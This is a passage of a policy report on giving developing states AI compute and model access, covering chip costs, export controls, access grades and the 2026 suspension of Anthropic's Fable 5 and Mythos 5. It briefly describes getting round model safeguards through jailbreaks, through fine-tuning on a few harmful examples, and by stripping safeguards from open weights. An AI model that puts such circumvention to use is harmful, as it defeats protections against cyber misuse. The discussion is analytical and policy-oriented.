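Compute is usually measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) showed that a single chip could fine-tune a large open-weight model (train it further on new examples) in 24 hours. Google DeepMind trained its weather model, GraphCast, on 32 chips for about four weeks, or some 21,500 chip-hours. The trained model produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one chip.

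Building a language model from scratch takes far more computing. The Indian government gave the company Sarvam 4,096 chips for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours, to train one for Indian languages. Commercial rates for chips like Nvidia's H200 are around $2 to $4 an hour, depending on the contract. At an assumed $2.50, the three jobs would cost about $60, $54,000 and $45 million. These figures are rough because the teams used different chips.

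Most of what a developing state would want is relatively cheap. Dennis and colleagues point out that leading models work best in English, and think that local developers would be more likely to work on regional diseases, local farming and systems that tolerate poor connections. A government would also need compute to run the applications its developers built, and would have to keep paying for it as long as people used them.

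### Chips at home, a regional centre or rented hours

A sponsor can give a state chips to keep, a share in a computing centre that several states run together, or an account with a cloud provider abroad. Dennis and colleagues doubt that frontier states, which value control over where chips go, would often buy them for other governments. They consider shared pools of compute and subsidised computing hours more feasible.

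A government has the most control when the chips are in its own country. Its health ministry can process patient records without sending them abroad, and no foreign company can close its account. The cost of each hour of use depends on how busy the chips are. If 200 H200s cost $10 million with servers, networking and a room to put them in, last five years, and need $900,000 a year for electricity and staff, they cost $2.9 million a year. If the chips run constantly, each hour costs about $1.65, well below the rental price. If they run 30 per cent of the time, each hour of use costs about $5.50. Owning is cheaper than renting only if the chips are in use at least about two-thirds of the time, and few universities could keep them that busy.

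Even a weak grid can power 200 H200s, which need about 0.28 megawatts by the figures used earlier. But the chips need a steady supply, so where power cuts are common the owner would also pay for batteries or diesel.

Rented computing time requires no construction and can start within days, and the customer pays only for what it uses. Dennis and colleagues consider the provider's ability to grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access an advantage, but a recipient might well see it as the main drawback. They also distinguish between renting raw machines, which suits skilled engineers, and renting machines with tools already set up, which suits everyone else.

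Distance does little to hinder training a model on computers abroad. Nairobi is about 6,300 kilometres from Frankfurt, so a signal needs at least 63 milliseconds to get there and back, a delay nobody would notice during training. Uploading the data takes longer. A hospital with 100 terabytes of scans and a connection of one gigabit a second would need more than nine days.

A regional computing centre stays busier than a national one because its members may need it at different times. They can also choose a site with cheap and reliable power. However, the host government could cut off another member's access during a dispute.

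| | Chips in the country | Shared regional centre | Rented hours abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off access | The state itself, though it relies on foreign parts and software | The host country or the other members | The provider or its government |
| Time to start | A year or more | Several years | Days or weeks |
| Electricity needed at home | 0.28 megawatts for 200 chips | None, except in the host country | None |
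| Price of a useful hour | About $1.65 if always busy, $5.50 if mostly idle | Probably low, if members keep it busy | About $2.50 |

### Three public schemes

India subsidises computing time on chips located in the country. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.2 billion over five years and a target of at least 10,000 chips. Cloud companies bid to supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the user's bill rather than buying the chips itself. By late 2025 the government reported about 38,000 chips at an average price to users of about 65 rupees, or 75 US cents, an hour.

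One team can use only part of the advertised total. The chips belong to more than a dozen companies and include several makes, so a developer that needs thousands of identical chips wired together has few options. Users have to apply, and a committee reviews large requests. Users still pay at least 60 per cent of the cost, which is a lot for a university department.

Europe has gone furthest with shared machines. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, national governments and companies, helped build the LUMI supercomputer in a former paper mill in Kajaani, Finland, where hydropower was cheap and the grid had spare capacity. LUMI has about 12,000 AMD chips. EuroHPC controls half of its time, and the eleven countries that co-financed it divide the rest according to what they paid. Researchers use it free of charge if reviewers approve their project. EuroHPC also offers small companies up to 50,000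 chip-hours, worth $125,000 at the assumed price, through a faster procedure. Apart from the applications and queues, the main obstacle has been software, because most AI code is written for Nvidia chips and teams had to adapt theirs before they could start.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Italy opened the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome in 2025, mainly to help African start-ups. The hub has no large computer of its own and connects start-ups with partners that do. It cites research with Zindi, an African network of data scientists, that found only about 5 per cent of Africa's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. The hub depends on what its partners donate, so it can do little about a shortage that large.

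### Do developing states need the help?

Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that sharing AI's benefits is unnecessary because markets will spread them anyway. Developing countries have growing populations and incomes, so companies want to sell to them, and software crosses borders more easily than machinery. For example, someone in Accra with a credit card can already rent time on a chip in Europe.

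This argument is stronger for finished models than for compute. A company can sell a model to another million users at little cost, but when a customer in Ghana uses a chip-hour, nobody else can use it. When chips are short, providers have a strong incentive to serve their largest customers first.

The report's own figures support another objection, that a model trained on free chips is no use to people without internet access. About a third of the world's people have no reliable access. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37 per cent of the population was online in 2023, and one study there found access at 47 per cent in towns and 12 per cent in the countryside. For the poorest states, fibre and electricity would probably do more good than chip-hours. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, partly because these carry little risk.

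Writers who stress self-determination argue that access to compute is no substitute for owning it. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Abeba Birhane argues that Western AI fits African problems badly, hinders the development of local products and leaves the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. On that view, cheap hours on an American cloud could make matters worse by deepening a state's dependence on its American supplier.

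Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could renege on promised help after a recipient had built its plans around it, leaving the recipient more vulnerable than if it had never accepted. A sponsor could also attach conditions that block the recipient's independence, such as exclusive use of one company's cloud or a ban on developing competing models.

Whether a state should pay extra to host AI chips at home depends on what kind of independence it wants. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, distinguishes between where the machines are, which company runs them and who makes the chips. A national data centre can give a state control over the first two, but hardly any state will control the third. Hosting chips at home is therefore worth the extra money if a government fears losing access to its own data, but it won't end the government's dependence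 on Washington, which controls where Nvidia may sell.

### A pool of 10,000 chips

Suppose the agency rents 10,000 H200s and shares them equally among 50 states. Running all year at $2.50 an hour, they cost

10,000 × 8,760 × $2.50 = $219 million a year.

Each state would get 200 chips, or 1.75 million chip-hours a year, worth $4.4 million. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that Google spent $191 million on compute to train Gemini Ultra, and the whole pool would cost slightly more than that each year. They also mention an American partnership that pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries. That sum would fund the pool for about five and a half months.

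A state's share would be plenty for fine-tuning and forecasting, but building a national language model on Sarvam's scale would take a full year of ten states' shares.

The same share looks larger beside the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which sets a monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and a ban at 10²⁴. At the working rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a state's 200 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about 35 hours and the ban in 145 days. In a full year they could perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each of the 50 states could break the proposed ban with its own allowance. The whole pool, used for one job, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in 29 days.

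The number of chips matters less than the number of chip-hours. A state that saved up its year's allowance and spent it on the whole pool could do the same 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a week. And since chip-hours have a price, so does a forbidden run. One dollar buys 0.4 chip-hours, which gives

0.4 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

so 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.7 million. A more generous pool makes larger runs possible in exact proportion.

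| Chips for each state | Cost for 50 states a year | Largest run on one share in a year | Time for one share to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $22 million | 2.5 × 10²³ | 4 years |
| 200 | $219 million | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 145 days |
| 2,000 | $2.2 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 14 days |

Anyone with $1.7 million can in principle rent the same hours commercially, so the pool adds the most risk where users couldn't otherwise pay for them. The pool might even be safer than the market if the agency ran the machines and stopped any job that exceeded a compute limit. If the chips were spread across fifty buildings, the agency would have to send inspectors. Compute limits also miss some dangerous work, since removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of 10²² FLOP.

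### How chips and hours go astray

A gift of compute is easy to resell. A state that got its hours free could sell the whole allowance for $4.4 million at a market price of $2.50 an hour. A reseller who paid India's subsidised price of 75 cents an hour would still make about $3 million a year on the same number of hours. A Chinese laboratory short of chips would be a natural customer.

Besides smuggling chips across a border, as in the cases described above, companies can use them remotely. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips rented time on them in South-east Asian data centres. Until November, US controls covered only shipments. The best-known dispute concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed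 operates Malaysian data centres, spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia's chips in two years and denies passing any to China.

Governments often know little about who uses the data centres in their countries. In late November, Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of its data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The analyst Royce Tan said in the article that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Some operators only provide the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines, and may know little about who uses the compute.

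A regional centre would need to solve this problem before it opened. It could check who its users are and limit each account, which is easier for a public body than for a company that rents out computing power. But it would also need to know whom its users work for, because a genuine Kenyan start-up could be training a model under contract for a company in Shenzhen.

### The November 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department tried to close the remote route with the rule on rented compute that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chair,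 John Moolenaar, as saying America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

The first part of the rule applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS judges applications case by case. This part of the rule does not cover systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

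"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch for the figure. Data centres that work as one pooled system count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between them. The limit is generous by the standards of the treaty drafts, since 750 chips would reach Scher and colleagues' forbidden level in about 39 days at the rate used above.

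Exporters have to find out how a data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls those customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS will presume that the exporter knew if the data centre can't or won't answer. The requirement also applies when a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company, as in the Kenyan case.

The rule applies to chips already delivered. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), if a data centre later begins serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

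The second part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS says present a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* (2026).

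Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. BIS also warns that it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, downgrade their status in the export control system or put the people involved on the Entity List.

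BIS also narrowed the ways chip designers in countries that need licences can have advanced chips made elsewhere. It formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration drew up and nobody enforced. Other countries, including Egypt and Pakistan, face licence requirements because BIS restored older rules for certain country groups. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

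### What a control on China does to everyone else's offer

Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia had 117 approved data-centre projects when the rule came out, and that its trade minister promised to tell them what Washington required once it had clarified the rule. A week later, the second finance minister said "We will comply." The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (2026) cites the bank CIMB's worst case, in which data centres lose six months of operation and developers postpone a quarter of construction, cutting Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points. Even that loss would be modest, and Malaysia has far more at stake in data centres than most developing states do.

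Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the US chip export rule for American firms on 1 December but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The United States and Malaysia so disagree over who may own the computing hardware, the question that matters most to writers on self-determination.

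If the United States, as a sponsor of the agency, promised Malaysia or Brazil a national compute centre, officials there would know that BIS had listed their countries because of what some companies did, and that it could refuse a licence if it found their customs service too lax. Countries not on the list would know that they could be added later. Press reports before the rule came out said that an earlier version of the list included Norway and South Africa. The terms have also changed repeatedly, even for governments that did nothing differently. In January 2025 the US announced a worldwide system, in May it abandoned that system without replacing it, and 18 months later it singled out five countries.

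The rule would also affect the pool. The arms-embargo group includes poor countries such as Somalia, Sudan, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If those four joined and each used its 200 chips through domestic companies, together they would use 800, above the limit of about 750. As the rule is written, the exporter supplying a regional centre abroad would then need a licence because of those four members. Renting them hours inside the United States would probably not raise this problem. American policy therefore makes it easiest to offer developing states rented hours, the form of compute they control least.

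The new rule is, however, lighter than the worldwide system it replaced, and most developing states are not on the list. Congress would be unlikely to fund a compute pool that Chinese laboratories could rent, so any offer may need some control on diversion. A country that policed its data centres well would also have reason to expect licences, but it would depend on BIS's judgement, whereas under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement an international agency would decide who had earned access.

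The less a developing state trusts that an offer will arrive, the larger the offer must be for it to join. In the invented figures, the state loses $40 million a year by joining and gains $21 million a year from safety and from avoiding exclusion. The offer must therefore be worth at least $19 million a year after allowing for the chance that it never arrives. A 200-chip share, worth $4.4 million at market prices, falls far short even if delivery is certain. The table shows what 50 such states would need.

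| Chance of delivery, p | Value needed for each state | Chips for each state | Yearly cost of the pool | Time for one share to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $19 million | 870 | $0.95 billion | 33 days |
| 0.6 | $32 million | 1,450 | $1.6 billion | 20 days |
| 0.4 | $48 million | 2,170 | $2.4 billion | 13 days |

If a rule like November's lowered a government's estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.4, the sponsors would have to promise about $800 million more a year to keep it interested. This would also let each member exceed the limit in the proposed training ban a week sooner. A state that placed a high value on having its own machines might accept fewer chips, while one without engineers to use them would value them well below the market price.

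## Access to advanced models

A government without the engineers to run its own chips can still use a model that someone else has trained. An AI agency could offer its members access to such models. The value of the offer would depend on the kind of access and on who could revoke it.

### Four grades of access

The simplest form of access is a ready-made application, such as a phone service that answers farmers' questions about crop disease. Users need no technical skill, and an application that does only one job has little potential for misuse.

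With hosted access, the customer sends questions to a model on the provider's servers. The provider can log the questions, refuse some and close the account. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check each exchange and block requests that look like cyberattacks. Users sometimes get past these safeguards with jailbreaks, which Anthropic thinks no developer can rule out. A hospital or bank using hosted access also has to send its data abroad.

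Some providers let customers adapt a hosted model by training it further on their own examples, so a ministry in Malawi could get a version that answers well in Chichewa. The same process can remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to undo the safety training of an OpenAI model through the company's own service. Providers therefore have to test each adapted version again. The adapted version also stays on the provider's servers, so if the ministry lost access, it would lose its Chichewa model too.

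The last grade of access is a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a model. Param 2, built by India's government-backed developer BharatGen, has 17 billion of them. At two bytes each, they fill 34 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in under five minutes. Anyone with the file can run the model offline, and the developer cannot see how they use it or take it back. The copy does not improve, however, so a government that wants next year's model still depends on the developer to release it.

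| Grade | What the user can do | Who can end it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made application | One job | The provider or its government | Bad advice |
| Hosted access | Anything the provider allows | The provider or its government | Jailbreaks |
| Adapted hosted model | The same, in a local language or special field | The provider or its government | Training that removes safeguards |
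| Copy of the weights | Anything, even offline | Nobody | Users can strip out safeguards for good |

### What states can already get

Most governments can buy hosted access or download a model for free. Dennis and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. Prices are also falling. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

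Free models are somewhat behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open-weight, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of only about three months for open-weight models from all countries. A school or clinic would hardly notice either gap. An agency that offered ordinary hosted access would mostly be paying for something states could buy themselves, or saving them from using a slightly older model.

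Prices for the best models may not stay low. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from an advisory body to the French government, warns that companies have heavily subsidised access to these models and may end the subsidies once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. This is compatible with the falling prices that Gomes describes, because a fixed level of ability gets cheaper while the newest models stay expensive. Epoch's slowest measured decline was ninefold a year, so a service that costs $18 million now might cost $2 million next year. Sponsors could therefore cheaply guarantee today's ability at today's price, but a guarantee covering each new model would cost far more and matter more to the recipient.

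The market also serves small languages badly. Chichewa speakers have little money to spend on AI, and their language makes the service more expensive. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Param 2 covers English and 22 Indian languages because the Indian government paid for it. Few smaller states could fund such a model, but an agency could adapt one open-weight model to dozens of languages and give every member the weights.

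### Early use of models that find security flaws

No government can simply buy the models that developers consider too dangerous for general release. Anthropic first shared its Mythos model in April 2026 with a limited group of organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. By June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access through a programme called Project Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Bloomberg, 2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

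OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, the French, German and Polish national agencies and a Ukrainian ministry among the users. ENISA and a partner body used several companies' models to review 27 software projects, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they checked. Poland's team found six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, which are popular in poorer countries because they are cheap. MikroTik fixed the flaws for everyone, so countries without access to the models, such as Malawi, also benefit.

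That spillover doesn't extend to software nobody else uses. A tax system written by a local contractor gets no free check from Poland. Governments also have less time to fix flaws. Outlook Business' *Facing AI-Powered Attackers, India's AI Labs Race* cites a study that found the average time attackers take to exploit a newly found flaw has fallen from 745 days to 44 in five years. Early use of a restricted model would let a small state find flaws in its own software before attackers do.

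Knowing about security flaws helps only if someone can repair them. A 2022 ransomware campaign cost ten Costa Rican institutions about 14 times their combined cybersecurity spending the year before, according to a Digital Cooperation Organisation report described in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). Costa Rica already had a strategy, a response team and an audit that had identified the ministry that later failed, but it lacked the money and an operational plan to act on them.

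### The price of one offer

Suppose the agency makes an offer to a country the size of Ghana, with about 35 million people. The offer includes 30 billion tokens a month for cyber defence, which would be generous for one country, since NATO has used up to 300 billion. It also gives an AI assistant to 200,000 teachers, nurses and farm advisers. Each of them asks 20 questions a day on 220 working days a year, and each question uses 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

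Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If 95 per cent of the cyber team's tokens are input, because the model mostly reads code, the average price is $6 per million.

| Part of the offer | Amount a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 360 billion tokens | $2.2 million |
| Assistant for public workers | 1.76 trillion tokens | $17.6 million |
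| Adaptation to one local language | 50,000 examples written by speakers, at an assumed $6 each | $0.3 million |
| **Total** | | **$20.1 million** |

A restricted model may cost several times as much. At five times the price, the cyber budget line would reach $10.8 million. If the workers wrote in a language that needed three times as many tokens as English, the assistant would cost $53 million. A smaller model at a tenth of the price would cut that to $5.3 million, and many teachers would be happy with it.

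The total is just above the $19 million that the developing state in the invented example needs if it is sure the offer will arrive. But the offer is worth its full price only to a government that would have bought all of it anyway. Cyber defence, the cheapest large item, is probably worth more to the recipient than it costs, because money alone cannot buy it. A rival AI power would want little of this. China has its own models, and Washington would worry about Chinese companies copying American ones.

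### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models available.

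The order was Washington's first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* on Mondaq.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It says Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that caused the alarm as misleading, according to a Times report relayed by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

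David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, soon said that the administration hoped to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the problem. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI said that it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners approved by the US government. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

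Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's letter also required Anthropic to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Deutsche Welle's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

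Foreign cyber defenders waited longer than Fable's ordinary users, who regained access after 19 days. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's international partners. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*, some Indian agencies received Mythos early in June and soon lost it. In July an Indian official said the country was still seeking access. The press did not report until November that India's cybersecurity agency had Mythos and was running small experiments, so the interruption there apparently lasted about five months.

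### How other governments reacted

British, French, Finnish and German politicians all took the suspension of access to Anthropic's models as a warning about dependence (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Fortune, 2026). The British MP Al Carns said hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut off its users. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, "strongly condemns" the decision in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026).

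The order came weeks after India joined Project Glasswing. In *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, Das and Aryan (2026) report that an Indian official said the government would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, told them that losing Fable 5 hardly mattered but losing Mythos 5 was a setback. This fits the market, where customers can replace a general assistant within a day.

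The episode also strengthened calls for Indian models. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and a turn to open-source models. Others, including Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, had argued that India would gain more from building applications than from racing to make the largest models (Outlook Business, *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*).

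If many governments build their own advanced models, an AI agency's work will get harder because it will have more developers to inspect. A credible promise of access to such models would give governments less reason to start building them.

### A promise that the provider cannot keep alone

The suspension lasted nineteen days, about 5 per cent of a year, so a government that expected one such interruption every year might still set p at 0.95. But on 12 June nobody outside Washington knew how long the order would last. A cyber alarm is also likely to frighten Washington just when foreign defenders most need the model.

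The recipients did nothing to cause the cut-off. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. A developing state could follow every rule of an AI agency and still lose access to its models because of a jailbreak found in Seattle. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers, so a company's signature on an access agreement offers little assurance unless its government signs too. Buying from two American companies would not have helped much, since the administration was restraining OpenAI's release at the same time.

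IAPP published a dissenting view that the episode was probably a security problem in need of rules, and certainly not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. That is plausible, given how quickly Washington reversed the order once it had a fix and some commitments. The motive makes no difference to a hospital that loses its model, but it affects what would prevent a repeat. Agreed technical rules could stop a panic over a minor jailbreak, but they would do little against a government that wanted to punish the recipient.

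### Whether closed weights are safer

Downloaded weights would have kept working after 12 June, so open-weight models are the obvious alternative to any offer of hosted access. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting weights can undermine safety. Most countries cannot train advanced models, he says, so if they lose open ones they become more dependent on foreign clouds or turn to informal and unsupervised channels, and regulators see less of what people do with AI. He cites chip smuggling after 2022 and a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. He adds that closed models are vulnerable too, since the ten-example attack worked on both kinds.

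Gomes's evidence concerns chips and office workers, so it only indirectly supports the claim about weights. The comparison between open and closed models is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak in Fable 5 for every user in under three weeks, but nobody can remotely fix a copy of a model on someone else's laptop. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes. He proposes building controls into chips instead, to record what they run and limit unapproved jobs, under an institution with a role like the IAEA's. But chips already sold lack those controls, and small models run on ordinary computers.

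Attackers already use AI for hacking. In October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency reported that attackers had deliberately used AI agents against organisations there, and in November the European Commission confirmed an attack on it that involved AI tools. Public reports rarely identify the model used, so these cases do not show whether open or closed models do more harm. The evidence on biology is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, but the estimates are compatible with a moderate benefit from AI, and the models tested are now more than a year old. According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, several developers strengthened their safeguards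 in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

Keeping the most capable models' weights closed seems worthwhile mainly because it gives defenders time. If open models reach the same ability about seven months later, defenders have that long to find and repair software flaws with Mythos before criminals can download a comparable model. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and better laboratory controls take years to develop.

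Closed weights can also leak. Security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale designed by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A former White House official told the Financial Times that level 3 falls well short of what would stop a state like China, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). If the developers cannot protect their own copies from foreign intelligence services, they should not send copies of a restricted model to fifty ministries. An agency could sensibly distribute the weights of open or nearly open models, adapted to local languages, and offer restricted models only through hosted access.

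A police state with hosted access to a model like Mythos could use it to find flaws in its tax software, but also in a journalist's phone or a neighbour's power grid. The provider would need to limit each account to software that the recipient owns or operates, and keep logs that the agency could review. Some governments would refuse those terms because an American company could also learn from the logs where their systems are weak.

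### Access as a means of coercion

Dennis and colleagues note that frontier states may welcome the dependence that shared access creates, because they can use it to influence recipients. Washington has cut off digital services for political reasons before. The French council gives two examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 to comply with a Trump order, though it soon obtained a licence to continue. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that unilateral control may give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

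One protection is to fix the grounds for cutting access in advance. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the June technique would score very low on the first. An agency could write a similar scale into its access agreements and require a notice period before cutting access for anything below the top score. It should not leave the drafting to the companies, because they lose money from every suspension.

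A fallback limits the damage when suspension happens anyway. In June, Anthropic's older models kept working, and an agreement could promise that the previous generation would always stay available. A better fallback is a copy of an open-weight model on machines at home, which no foreign government can switch off. If the copy gives a fraction f of the benefit of the hosted model, and the hosted model arrives with probability p, the share of the promised value that a state can expect is

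f + p × (1 − f)

Abhishek Upperwal, founder of Soket AI Labs, thinks Indian models could at first reach 60 to 70 per cent of frontier models' ability in cybersecurity. If f is 0.65 and p is 0.5, the state can expect 82.5 per cent of the offer's value instead of 50 per cent. In the invented example, the sponsors would then need to promise the state $23 million a year to persuade it to join, instead of $38 million. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the copy, which needs staff and some of the compute described earlier.

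The French council thinks that hosting a closed American model in a domestic data centre may help a state negotiate with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off. The agency could hold reserve copies of closed models and run them for members whose access a government had suspended without good grounds. Similarly, since 2019 the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot get reactor fuel elsewhere and are complying with their safeguards agreements. Washington might accept such a reserve for a year-old model, but it would not let Mythos be stored abroad.

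Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Developing states could buy access from this group, and having a competing supplier would reduce the harm if the US cut them off. They would still depend on foreign servers, and the group would need a model close enough to the frontier to be worth running.

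## Money and training

The June order cut off India's access to Mythos for about five months, but no foreign government can take back a grant that the recipient has already spent. Money is also the most flexible offer, because a government can spend it on power lines, salaries or a testing laboratory. Money would not persuade a rival AI power to join. China, for example, pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, so it would be one of the agency's main donors.

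In UN consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions in 2026, governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, institutions and equipment. Most other groups put safety first, according to the trade site Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

### The UN's proposed fund

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), outside experts on the United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools in countries that cannot otherwise get them. The experts estimated that it would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies.

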